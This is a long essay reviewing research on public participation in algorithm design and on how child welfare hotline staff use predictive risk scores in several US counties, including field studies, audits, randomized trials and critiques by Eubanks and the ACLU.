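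The team then ran the vote on five months of past donations. On the Gini index, where 0 means that every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 means that one recipient gets everything, the dispatchers' real choices scored 68 and the algorithm's scored 42. Picking recipients at random scored 32, so spreading the food more evenly is easy if that is the only goal. The more impressive result is that the algorithm also sent more food to poorer areas while the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. But this was a simulation that applied only some of the constraints dispatchers face, and no volunteer had to accept the trips.

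The people who ate the food had no models to represent them, because 412 Food Rescue lacked their contact details and the researchers thought these recipients knew too little about how the service worked. Pantry staff represented them instead. Nearly all the participants were white. Delgado and colleagues are wary of stand-ins like these. They are also wary of using models as proxies for people, because a model's votes still reflect a person's old views after that person changes their mind.

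*WeBuildAI* named a field deployment as the next step. Researchers have since used the idea and its data in other ways. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) used models of 18 of the stakeholders to test a method in voting theory. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), which builds AI systems out of many contributors' models, suggests that contributors could govern these systems by Borda voting, but doesn't implement it. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a method for dividing a budget among projects, participants also decide how much weight individual votes should have relative to values the group has agreed on, so the weighting is an explicit part of the process, as it was in Pittsburgh. Some AI developers have also sought public input into model training.

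### Two recent projects

Large language models made it much easier to turn workshop ideas into a working tool. For *Empowering Social Service with AI*, Tan, Soh and colleagues (2025) worked with two government-funded social service agencies in Southeast Asia. In November 2023, 27 staff attended 90-minute workshops, where they wrote about their daily work and its difficulties, sketched possible AI tools, and then listed their concerns. Their biggest complaint was paperwork, especially rewriting the same material in different formats. The researchers built a prototype on GPT-4 that turned rough notes into standard reports, assessed risks and suggested plans for helping clients.

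In May 2024, another 24 staff tried the tool on anonymized files from their own cases. Several said they could paste its reports straight into their records. Its assessments were less reliable. In one case of family conflict it didn't mention the violence, and in another it proposed a family workshop for a client who didn't want outside help. Staff disagreed about whether junior colleagues would rely on it too much. A newer model would probably miss fewer of the risks that appear in the notes, but it would still lack any information that workers hadn't written down.

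*Adopt-an-AI-Researcher* (Sami, Rasheed and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-week engagement in 2025 with a European energy company that wanted to know where it could use AI. Two researchers held 16 group interviews with 15 employees from nine parts of the business, most of them chosen because they were senior or had a broad view of the work. The engagement produced a list of 41 possible uses and two demonstrations, one that drafted replies to customers' emails and one that searched internal documents.

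Forecasting was one of the needs employees raised most often, but the researchers ranked it fifth of six categories because the company's historical data wasn't in a usable form. They ranked reporting first because the documents already existed and staff could check the output. The ranking is sensible and probably useful to other firms deciding where to begin. Nobody has yet reported whether the company adopted any of the 41 uses, and the researchers didn't ask participants what they thought of the process.

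In both projects the organization was interested in generative AI before anyone asked the staff. The social workers had more influence over the outcome, because their complaints about paperwork became options in the prototype. At the energy company, management set the question, employees described the problems, and the researchers ranked the possible uses for company stakeholders to review. The questions in both projects presupposed that AI would be used. One workshop prompt was "How can AI help you in your work?", and the energy company's employees had to say which challenges to prioritize "for AI-driven solutions". Both projects also asked about concerns, but a project set up to find uses for AI can record concerns more easily than it can act on them. The agencies' clients took no part, although they are at risk if a report leaves out the violence. Other researchers have included families,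 through focus groups about child welfare tools.

### Participation as cover

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organization appears to involve people so that its plans look legitimate. They point to city planning, where workshops can become a performance once a permit requires them. They argue that machine learning makes this worse. A company may consult one community early on and then sell the product elsewhere without consulting anyone there, to avoid the added cost.

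Concern about token participation is much older than machine learning. Arnstein describes a meeting in New Haven where officials asked for a show of hands on each part of a plan they had already written. An observer compared the questions, which included whether people were in favor of a health clinic, to asking who favors motherhood.

WeBuildAI offers some support for the critics. Eight participants came to see 412 Food Rescue more favorably, and some wanted to volunteer more or accept more donations, before the algorithm had allocated any food. The researchers count this as a benefit, and it may be one, but it would be just as useful to an organization with a bad algorithm. But the participants' weights did change which recipients the software recommended, which can't be said of the vote in New Haven. One volunteer also trusted the organization less after seeing how little weight its staff's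 models gave to poverty and access to food, which she would probably not have learned from a process that was purely for show.

Some of the researchers Delgado and colleagues interviewed defended limited participation as better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues reply that it can be worse than nothing if it uses people's time and ideas for someone else's purposes, or takes the place of a more serious process.

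Sloane and colleagues argue that people whose labor improves an AI system should be able to consent, opt out and receive compensation. Rennie, Nabben and colleagues (2026), in *Building the Loop*, show that opting out can be simple. Their software asks members of an online community for permission before it copies a message into the researchers' notes. When one contributor changed their mind, clicking "Revoke" deleted the copy. But pay and consent only protect individuals. They don't ensure that anyone acts on what participants say, and *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people tire of being asked if nothing comes of it.

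Giving participants decision rights addresses that problem more directly. The organizer can state at the start which decisions participants will make, which they will only advise on, and what happens if they say no. Workers with bargaining rights may be able to insist on this, but housing applicants usually can't. If participants have a veto, it also matters whom they represent. Six tenants who happened to answer an email have a weak claim to block something that thousands of others might want, so the more power a panel has, the more it matters how its members were selected.

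The strongest right is the option not to build, which is only real if the question comes up before anyone has signed a contract. In Denver, Model Cities planners thought residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. Residents explained that those shops also gave credit and cashed welfare checks, which hardly anyone else in the neighborhood would do. The planners dropped the classes and agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Arnstein classifies this as consultation, so the outcome depended on the planners' willingness to listen. The social workers' complaint about rewriting the same material might have had a similarly simple solution, such as persuading the agencies to accept one format, but the next question in the workshop was how AI could help.

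## What child welfare screeners do with a risk score

Since August 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which families to investigate for neglect. The tool gives each report a *risk score*, a number that ranks a case by the predicted chance of a stated future event. The county has let researchers sit beside its staff and analyze its records, which few agencies do. Readers could cite the resulting studies as evidence that staff correct the tool, ignore it, or defer to it.

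### From the phone call to the decision

A teacher, relative or neighbor calls the hotline. The call screener asks about the child and the home, such as whether there is food in the fridge and whether the parents use drugs, and looks up the family in county databases. This takes 25 to 35 minutes on average, including the written report. The screener then runs the tool to get a risk score and recommends either screening the report in, so that the county investigates the family, or screening it out. A supervisor reads the report, the score and the recommendation, and makes the final decision.

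Pennsylvania requires an investigation whenever someone alleges abuse. Staff decide whether to investigate suspected neglect and other concerns short of abuse, so the Allegheny studies concentrate on those reports. An investigation may bring a family help, but it is also often the family's first contact with an agency that can take the children away.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the tool's first version, which the county used until late 2018 and which contained two models. The re-referral model predicted whether someone would report a child again within two years of a screen-out. The placement model predicted whether the county would place the child in foster care within two years of a screen-in.

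Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20. The developers had divided children into twenty equal groups by predicted risk. A score of 20 put a child in the 5% with the highest predicted risk, but it did not mean that removal was certain. Staff saw only the highest score across both models and all the children on the report. Scores of 1 to 9 counted as low risk, 10 to 14 as medium and 15 to 20 as high. If any child had a placement score of 18 or more, the tool marked the report as a mandatory screen-in, though a supervisor could still screen it out by documenting a reason.

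In an invented example, a neighbor reports that Ana, who is 14, often stays home to look after Ben and Cara while their mother is out. The screener runs the tool, then adds Cara's father to the report. The county once investigated him over children he has with someone else. For simplicity, adding him changes only one score in this example.

| Child | Re-referral score | Placement score without the father | Placement score with the father |
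|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 14 | 16 | 11 | 11 |
| Ben, 9 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| Cara, 2 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

Without the father, staff see a 16, which is high risk. They can't tell from the number that it belongs to Ana, or that it predicts another phone call rather than a removal. With the father, Cara's placement score reaches 18 and the report becomes a mandatory screen-in, although the neighbor's story hasn't changed. If Ana's re-referral score had been 19 and nobody's placement score had passed 17, staff would have seen a higher number but no mandatory label.

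Showing the highest score also makes large families look riskier. The scale has twenty equal groups, so a child drawn from the data behind it had a 15% chance of a placement score of 18 or higher. For three children with independent scores, the chance that at least one reaches 18 is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. Siblings share parents and records, so the true figure is lower, but it is still above 15% unless their scores always match.

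The second version dropped the re-referral model. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that re-referral was less strongly linked to serious abuse and neglect, the outcome the county cared about most. The county also added broad categories of allegation, such as "Neglect", after staff asked for the tool to use what the caller had said.

### Sitting beside the screeners

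For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors in 2021, when the office was using the second version of the tool. For the contextual inquiry, they observed 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half.

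Screeners often knew things that the tool's data left out. One described a score that seemed high mainly because the records included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff overrode that score. In another case the score was low, but staff screened the report in because of what the caller said about a visiting relative. Screeners were also wary of "retaliation reports", in which parents in a dispute keep reporting each other. Repeated reports can raise the score, so a custody fight may look like growing danger to the child.

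They knew much less about how the tool worked. The county published documentation online but told staff little, because it worried that they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. So staff experimented by betting on what score a family would get, and some screeners ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how the score changed. They worked out a good deal this way, but they also believed that more people on a report meant a higher score, which was true for parents and alleged perpetrators but not for children.

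Screeners sometimes agreed with the tool more from pressure than from trust. They knew that an analytics team discussed at monthly meetings how often staff overrode mandatory screen-ins, and several thought there was an unspoken limit. One supervisor said "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Overrides also required a written explanation, and staff who used it to point out possible errors felt that the replies only defended the score. Some admitted to screening in families against their own judgment. The caseworkers who then had to investigate couldn't see the score, and sometimes complained.

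Interviews with 13 people can't show how many families this affected. But the county's decision records would list each of these cases as a human agreeing with the tool, so only interviews would reveal the disagreement.

### Predicting a removal, judging a report

The placement model estimates whether the county will remove a child within two years, while the screener wants to know whether the child is safe now, given what the caller has just said. Cheng and colleagues, whose interviews come from the same visits as Kawakami's, watched a screener handle a report with a score of 20. The family had a long history with the county, but the child was already incarcerated, so investigating the home would have achieved nothing. The screener wanted to screen the report out, even though the score may have been a good prediction.

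A family that pays for private therapy and has never dealt with the county leaves few records, so a child in danger may get a low score.

Removal also depends partly on the county's own decisions. One screener pointed out that only the agency can remove a child, so its involvement makes removal more likely. Another said that many children enter foster care because of conflict with a parent rather than abuse. A model trained on removals therefore reflects the county's past decisions as well as danger to children. This is a problem of construct validity, because removal is not the same as the harm the county wants to prevent.

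There is still a good case for the score. Its designers chose a long-term prediction because screeners already concentrate on immediate safety, and a series of minor reports can reveal a risk that no single call does. Cheng and colleagues also cite research in which children with higher scores on the second version had more injury-related hospital stays, which suggests the score reflects more than the county's own patterns of decision-making.

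The mismatch makes it hard to say whether staff or the score is right when they differ. Cheng and colleagues counted a screen-in as accurate if the county removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a screen-out as accurate if neither happened. By that measure, the tool alone would have been right 51.0% of the time, and staff using the tool were right 46.5%. But these outcomes are close to the ones the tool was built to predict, and staff weren't trying to predict them. The county's decisions also influenced the outcomes, so nobody knows what would have happened to a child if staff had decided differently.

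### The gap between Black and white children

Cheng and colleagues also compared staff decisions with a policy the county never adopted, which was to investigate every discretionary report with a score of 15 or more and no others.

| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool, 2015–16 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Tool alone, 2016–18 (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |
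| Staff with the tool, 2016–18 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |

Staff screened in 2,403 fewer Black children and 407 more white children than the tool alone would have. Most of the narrowing of the racial gap therefore came from staff screening out Black children whom the tool alone would have sent for investigation.

Few staff described this as a goal, and one supervisor called it "not the intention, just the outcome". Staff discounted high scores that seemed to come from a family's long contact with public services, and Black families tend to have more of that contact. Five screeners also said they considered racial bias in who gets reported.

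The finding is good evidence against replacing these staff with a cutoff, because the tool alone produced a wider gap at every cutoff from 10 to 20. It is much weaker evidence that the tool made decisions fairer. The gap families actually experienced went from 11.3 points to 9, and the county introduced the tool everywhere at once, around the same time as other policy changes. Discretion can also widen such gaps, as it did when judges in Kentucky departed from their pretrial tool's recommendations.

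### When the screen showed the wrong score

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses a software fault to study what happens when a score is wrong. Some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated scores as if parts of a family's history didn't exist. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they could see the correct records in the county's databases. The researchers compared the scores staff saw with recalculated ones, using data on 11,802 reports.

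Staff did not simply follow the displayed score, or they would have screened in reports with the same displayed score equally often, whatever the correct score was. Among reports that showed a score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. They screened in 66% of the reports marked mandatory, but 57% of those that the fault had marked by mistake.

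This pattern doesn't prove that anyone noticed an error. Staff who never looked at the score would produce much the same pattern, because they would be reading the records that the correct score summarizes. A comparison over time gives evidence that staff did use the tool. Before it was introduced, they screened in 58% of the reports that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterwards they screened in 71%, while the overall rate stayed at around 45%. So the tool changed some decisions, but staff continued to read the file for themselves.

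De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that staff coped with the fault partly because they had learned the job without a score. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022; a different Cheng) tested this in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*. They analyzed 28,736 reports handled by 76 screeners, of whom 11 were senior staff who had done the job before the tool arrived, 16 were regular staff who started afterwards, and 49 were temporary. For non-mandatory reports, all three groups were about 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to screen in a family when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct, after adjusting for differences between the reports. Staff don't seem to have needed experience without the tool to cope with the fault, at least in an open office where newer staff could discuss cases with senior colleagues.

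Newer staff followed the score slightly more closely than senior staff. Each extra point on the score went with a rise of 1.1 percentage points in their chance of screening a family in, compared with 0.8 for senior staff. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, the chance rose by about 21 percentage points for newer staff and 15 for senior staff. But newer staff were less likely to screen families in at any score, and the gap was widest for low-scoring families, at about ten percentage points at the bottom of the scale and four at the top.

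Staff were much less likely to correct scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Across all reports, the chance of a screen-in rose by about 12 percentage points when the score was too low, but fell by less than four when it was too high. Perhaps staff would rather investigate unnecessarily than miss a child in danger. The errors may also have differed in size, since replacing a family's history with zeros would mostly lower scores.

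The fault also affected the racial comparison because it was more likely to inflate white children's scores. At the same displayed score, staff screened in reports about Black children more often than reports about white children, which looks like bias, but the difference disappeared once Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for the fault.

They date the repair to February 2019, and decisions followed the score more closely after that. This could mean accurate scores matched what staff read in the files, or that staff came to trust the tool more. But the county had switched to the second version of the model only a few months before, so that could also be the reason.

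### Team meetings in Douglas County

The most direct evidence of how people react to a score comes from Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports to investigate. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts of meetings held soon after the county introduced its own tool. The county filmed 52 meetings, and the 41 usable recordings cover 207 reports. Only some teams could see the scores, as part of a randomized trial, so there are fewer than 207 reactions to a score.

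The Douglas tool used 460 facts from child welfare and public benefits records to predict whether a child would be removed to foster care within two years. It gave each child a score from 1 to 20, and the screen showed the predicted removal rate for each score. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and those with a 20 had a 35% chance. The tool didn't use the report being screened, and teams didn't have to act on any score.

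Teams spent an average of about three minutes on the family's history, four and a half on the new report and three on discussion before they opened the score. The transcripts therefore contain each team's opinion before and after it saw the score, whereas Allegheny's records contain only the final decision.

When the score matched their view, caseworkers said something like "makes sense" and went on to the next family. Eiermann and colleagues found no case of anyone questioning a score that supported the team's decision.

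Scores in the middle of the scale annoyed the caseworkers. The tool was least helpful in uncertain cases, when a second opinion would have been most welcome. After a long discussion of a difficult case, one team opened the score, found an 8, and learned nothing from it. Another caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant. The team had to decide whether to investigate, and no rule connected a 12 to either choice. The caseworkers discussed only the scores, not the predicted removal rates. A team could have used those rates to set a threshold, for example by investigating every child with more than a 10% chance of removal, but the rates differed little in the middle of the scale.

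When a score contradicted their judgment, caseworkers usually explained it away by saying it relied too much on old history, gave too much weight to factors like alcohol, or missed the context. One team screened out a neglect report with a score of 19 after a caseworker observed that the child wasn't malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually made it home from school. Another caseworker admitted that a score was surprising but added, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think."

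Some of these objections were sound, since the tool had no data on what the caller had reported. Others were guesses. Caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record raised the score, but this tool didn't use those records. Nobody objected when a low score supported a screen-out, even though it came from the same incomplete data.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In the first, a team had planned to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After they saw a score of 16, one caseworker urged the others to reconsider cuts that may or may not have been scratches. In the second, a team was going to screen out a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open report. The score was 20, and a caseworker was no longer comfortable doing nothing, so they alerted the colleagues handling the open report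 and proposed combining the two. In both cases, caseworkers reconsidered evidence they already had after seeing the score, and the change made the county more likely to look into the new allegation.

The researchers also tested whether teams screened in higher-scoring families more often, and found no significant association (*p* = 0.72). They take this as confirmation that the scores rarely changed decisions, but a correlation is a poor test of influence. A team that never saw the score would still screen in more high-scoring families if it weighed family history much as the model does. The lack of a correlation may mean that teams were judging something almost unrelated to the chance of removal, perhaps because they concentrated on the new allegation. The transcripts are better evidence, because they record people saying whether they had changed their minds.

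These caseworkers knew about the cameras, and one remarked "this is why they're watching us". They were also new to the tool, which the county has since updated. In Allegheny, staff who had used their tool for years thought they had become less likely to disagree with it, partly because they had stopped expecting their feedback to change anything. The Douglas teams may also have become less likely to disagree with their tool over time.

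### Why the two counties differ

The findings conflict less than they seem to, partly for statistical reasons. The margin of error in Douglas was too wide to detect an effect of 0.8 percentage points per point of score. Cheng and Chouldechova could detect an effect of that size among senior staff only because they had tens of thousands of reports. An effect that small would also be very hard to notice in a meeting, so most conversations would probably have sounded the same even if the Douglas scores had influenced decisions as much as Allegheny's did.

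The counties also used their scores differently. A Douglas team had already agreed on an answer when it opened the score, so several people had to change their minds for the score to alter the decision. In Allegheny, the supervisor had the score at the time of the decision. (The two papers from the 2021 visits differ on whether the screener ran the tool before or after making a recommendation.) Allegheny also had a default for the highest scores, and anyone who departed from it had to explain why in writing and might attract the analytics team's attention. Douglas had no default, but one team worried that a supervisor might overturn its decision "because of the score".

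Staff in both places relied on their own reading of the case when they had the records and the caller's account. They ignored a score when it gave no clear direction. They were most likely to defer to a score when it came with an instruction and disagreeing took effort. Cheng and Chouldechova found no clear link between the exact score and the decision among Allegheny's mandatory reports after adjusting for other differences, which suggests that the label influenced decisions more than the number did.

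But nobody has tested the label separately from the written explanation and the monitoring. A county could do so by showing every supervisor the same scores and removing the mandatory label for some of them, chosen at random. That would only show what makes staff comply. To find out whether they should, researchers would need to know what happened to the children, using a better measure of harm than whether the county later removed them from their homes.

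## What screening tools do to agencies and families

Child welfare agencies also use algorithms after hotline staff have made their decision. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes a private nonprofit agency in Wisconsin that takes over a family's case once state investigators have confirmed abuse or neglect. Over two years, Saxena observed 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 staff.

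### Extra work in a Wisconsin agency

The state required the agency to use CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths), a questionnaire with 104 items about a foster child. Its designers meant it to give everyone on a case the same picture of the child. An algorithm now uses the answers to choose one of five levels of foster care and to calculate how much the state pays the foster parents. The agency had also built its own tool, 7ei ("seven essential ingredients"), to plan services around a child's trauma. Staff used two more algorithms to track federal benchmarks and to estimate a child's risk of sex trafficking.

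Sixteen of the 20 interviewees said CANS had harmed social work because it did not account for trauma. The same number said they had to use the level of care it recommended, although children were more likely to settle with relatives than in a more restrictive foster home. CANS also did not factor in the shortage of foster homes, so a team could get a recommendation that nobody could carry out.

Caseworkers then had to get the case back on track, which Saxena and Guha call "repair work". They had little time for it because a case manager had about 20 cases and federal law requires states to move toward ending parental rights once a child has spent 15 of the last 22 months in foster care. Staff relied on their own expertise where they could, and 15 of the interviewees said the agency's decisions started from 7ei. Staff had no training in statistical thinking and knew CANS as an assessment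 form, so they didn't think of the automated parts that frustrated them as an algorithm.

Using one questionnaire to decide both a child's care and the foster parents' pay also seems unwise, because anyone afraid of losing a good foster home has a reason to overstate the child's needs.

Saxena and Guha report that 7ei led to better outcomes for families, but only after the agency had invested heavily in using it properly. The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the tool rather than the investment. The interviews also leave out most newcomers, since only two of the 20 interviewees were case managers, who visit the families and usually quit within two years.

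### What parents and caseworkers wanted instead

In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked whether agencies should use predictive tools at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people, including 14 parents affected by the child welfare system and 20 people with experience or education in child social work, with some people in both groups. The researchers worked independently of any agency and held two workshops for affected parents only. Each workshop included a short explanation of the tools, then an hour of discussion and an exercise in which participants wrote down ideas for changing the tools or the system.

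Most participants opposed the current tools because they thought the tools made existing problems worse. They believed agencies already punished families more than they helped them, and they feared the tools would increase surveillance. They also expected predictions based on past decisions to repeat past racism. Caseworkers elsewhere have been less hostile. In Douglas County, Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers objected to particular scores, but found no opposition to algorithms in principle.

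Participants also suggested tools that could evaluate the child welfare system and the people who work in it. Another tool could advise mandated reporters, such as teachers and doctors whom the law requires to report suspected maltreatment, when *not* to make a report. A third could direct resources to families before anything went wrong. Some participants preferred changes that needed little or no technology.

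The idea about mandated reporters is worth testing, since they make about three quarters of the reports in some counties. But it would still involve a prediction, and a teacher who followed bad advice might leave a child in danger without the agency hearing about it.

These participants can't represent all affected families. Thirteen were recruited through an organization for affected parents that also trains parent advocates. Most participants lived in New York or California, only one was a former foster youth, and nobody was under 18. Children who wish someone had investigated sooner might have different views.

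Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) objected that the participants hadn't seen the evidence that its tool reduces racial gaps, and that some of their complaints were about child welfare in general. Both points are reasonable, but that evidence doesn't address another suggestion from the workshops, that the county should give the money to families.

### Eubanks and Allegheny County

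The political scientist Virginia Eubanks is the best-known critic of the Allegheny tool. Her book *Automating Inequality* came out in January 2018. A letter in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2018) quotes her charge that the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting". The county replied that month that her account had "numerous inaccuracies", and Eubanks (2018) answered in February.

They disagreed about whether the tool targets poor families. Eubanks argues that the county has data only on families who use public services, so poor and working-class families get higher scores and more scrutiny. She quotes Erin Dalton, then the county's head of data analysis: "We definitely oversample the poor." Dalton added that the data could still help protect children. Eubanks also took the county's reply to mean that using public services raised the score for 55% of families.

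Before the tool, though, hotline staff searched the same county records by hand, so they too knew more about poor families than rich ones. Eubanks's criticism therefore applies to the records at least as much as to the model. But the model also gives each fact a fixed weight, and the county had refused to give her the weights.

Eubanks was less convincing about errors. By her account, the county acknowledged that 30% of the highest-risk cases were thrown out as baseless, which she called an unacceptable error rate. But the score predicts whether a child will later be removed from home, so a baseless report doesn't necessarily mean the prediction was unsound.

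The county's case for the tool has a similar weakness. Allegheny County says that before the tool, staff screened out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48% of the lowest-risk ones. If the model decided which cases were high-risk, these figures show only that staff disagreed with it. The county also commissioned an ethics review, which argued that it would be ethically problematic not to use a tool more accurate than current decisions. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) agreed. That argument depends on how accuracy is measured, and a child's removal from home is a doubtful stand-in for harm.

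A later audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) quantified some of Eubanks's concerns. According to Youth Today, it found that a record of using county mental health and other behavioral health programs could raise a child's score by as much as three points, on a scale that ends at 20. ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* describes families as "marked in perpetuity" because the model uses facts about them that they can never change. The auditors also found that the county could have built the tool, or displayed its results, in ways that might discriminate less without meaningfully changing its accuracy, according to the ACLU of Florida. This criticism is harder to dismiss than the one about biased records, because the county could act on it without waiting for better data. The auditors asked the county and the designers for comment and got no reply.

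### Did children and families fare better?

The county's main answer to its critics is that racial gaps shrank. Its 2024 review cites research by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which used reports unaffected by the tool as a comparison group. Among the highest-risk reports, the gap between the shares of Black and white children screened in fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Among children the county investigated, the gap in removal rates fell from 4.3 points to 1.2. Two of the tool's developers, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, coauthored the research.

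This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that the tool alone would have produced a wider gap, because Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with staff who did not. Staff using the tool could well be fairer than either staff or the tool alone.

Neither comparison shows whether children were safer. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested this in a randomized trial in Larimer County, Colorado, where teams of about six social workers meet to decide which reports to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the software showed teams the scores for randomly chosen households and hid the rest. The researchers linked the records of the 4,681 children in the trial to statewide hospital data, which the model had never used.

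When teams could see the score, hospital visits for injuries fell by 6 percentage points, or 29%. A broader index of harm fell by 0.06 standard deviations, a small change. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income halved. Teams also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, with no measurable rise in harm. They still investigated about 30% of reports overall.

Surprisingly, teams with the score didn't investigate more high-scoring children than teams without it. Their meeting notes suggest that they discussed cases better, paying more attention to every child on the report, who had custody, and what was new in the allegation. Unlike the Douglas teams, they saw the score before they deliberated, which may have made it more useful, although nobody has tested whether the order matters.

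The trial is the best evidence that such a tool can protect children, but the 29% effect may be too high. The tool could prevent an injury only if it changed what the team did for that child and the new response worked. Six children in every hundred is a lot to protect by reallocating the same number of investigations, even though teams got another chance when someone reported a family again. Grimon and Mills also based the hospital results on 3,431 children from the trial's first year, a choice they hadn't specified in advance, though the main results hold in the full sample. The findings about Black children are less certain because records identified only 3.6% of the sample, or roughly 170 children, as Black, and race was missing for 29%.

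*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) found weaker effects in another large western county. Vaithianathan led the development of the Allegheny and Larimer tools, so a larger effect would have reflected better on her work. The county's software could display scores in morning meetings but not in the afternoon. Haim and Vaithianathan started with about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, but their main estimates of screening decisions use only 6,845. In the analysis with the most controls, using the tool was associated with a screen-in rate about nine percentage points lower for low- and medium-risk reports and two to four points lower for the others. These estimates are imprecise, and the overall effect was mostly not statistically significant. The effects also faded over time, even though teams consulted the tool more often.

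Mornings and afternoons differed in other ways too. After the tool arrived, morning teams screened in 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, so the size of the gap before the tool matters a great deal. Haim and Vaithianathan say their method compares the change in the mornings with the change in the afternoons, but they acknowledge that unreliable timestamps made this kind of comparison impossible. Their study is therefore weak evidence that the tool had an effect of any particular size.

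They also report that removals within 75 days were more common when a team had used the tool, at 0.36% of children (about 16) compared with 0.13% (about 10). The teams had chosen when to use it, so the tool may not explain the difference.

Results from one county may not apply to another. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) compares more than a million investigations from 121 counties in eight states, in the year before each county adopted a tool and the year after. These counties used their tools during investigations, to help decide whether maltreatment had occurred, so the results apply only indirectly to hotlines. Almost all used Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, which flags children with a predicted risk above 50% for extra review.

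After adoption, the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell by 0.8 percentage points, from a national level of about 20%. It fell by 1.2 points for Hispanic children, 0.8 for Black children and 0.5 for white children. All of these declines except the one for white children were statistically significant, but the estimates for Black and white children are too close to show that the tools narrowed the gap between them. Among the 10% of children at highest risk, the confirmed share rose by 2.1 points. These children were 1.4 times as likely as the average child in the system to come from a family on public assistance. This fits Eubanks's prediction about poverty better than it fits fears about race.

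The tools were also supposed to stop maltreatment from recurring, but Eiermann found no sign that they did. Repeat confirmations within a year rose by 1.3 points, though his checks cast some doubt on whether the tools caused the rise.

### Why a tool can help on average and still be unwelcome

If the Larimer estimate is exactly right, then in a hypothetical county with 1,000 reported children, about 210 would go to hospital with an injury without the score, and about 150 with it. The county would investigate 300 children either way. The 60 children who avoid an injury would never know it, while a mother whom the county investigates because of ten-year-old records would be well aware of what happened to her. Hospital data would not include her fear or her missed shifts at work.

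She might also accept every number in the trial and still object, because the trial compared an agency that had a score with the same agency without one. Many workshop participants had a third option in mind, in which the agency spent the money on helping families or investigated fewer of them. None of these outcome studies tested that option.

Each kind of research answers a different question:

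| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| What extra work does a tool create for staff? | Observation and interviews |
| What do parents object to, and what would they prefer? | Workshops |
| How much does a mental health record raise a score? | An audit of the model |
| Does showing staff the score prevent injuries? | A randomized trial |
| Did confirmations change after many counties adopted tools? | Records from before and after |

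Outcome studies can test some of the families' fears, such as the fear that a tool will widen the racial gap in investigations. So far, the evidence mostly points to a smaller gap. That doesn't settle whether a parent should be able to see and contest her score, because that question isn't about averages.

### Which tools are still in use

Several places have dropped or blocked predictive tools. Saxena and Guha report that Illinois and Los Angeles County shut down early programs and that Oregon followed in June 2022. According to Stapleton and colleagues, agencies dropped many of the privately developed tools because of high error rates and secrecy about how they worked. In St. Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organized and blocked an algorithm meant to predict which children would get involved with the juvenile justice system.

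But predictive tools have also spread. A 2021 ACLU survey found that 26 states had considered using them in child welfare and 11 were doing so. By April 2024, Los Angeles County was using a decision aid again, as were Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas counties in Colorado. Allegheny County still uses the tool it introduced a decade ago and advises other places that are considering one.

By 2024, Allegheny's tool no longer showed staff a number for the clearest cases. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, staff see the label "high-risk protocol" and the software selects an investigation by default. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, they see "low-risk protocol" and the default is to screen the report out. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do.

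Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that other agencies consider something similar for high scores, because a tool that staff are free to ignore may have no effect. Grimon and Mills's results are evidence against that suggestion. Larimer's teams were good at recognizing high-scoring children who would turn out to be safe, so a rule that made them investigate every high score would probably have sent investigators to those children's homes.

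## How human oversight becomes nominal

An agency can assign someone to check every output of an AI system and still correct very few of its errors. The overseer has to look at the case, notice the error, have the authority to change the outcome, and then change it. In this invented example, the system makes 100 errors in a month:

| Step | Chance, given the steps before it | Errors that get this far |
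|---|---|---|
| The overseer looks properly at the case | 0.5 | 50 |
| She notices the error | 0.4 | 20 |
| She has the authority to change the outcome | 1 | 20 |
| She changes it | 0.5 | 10 |

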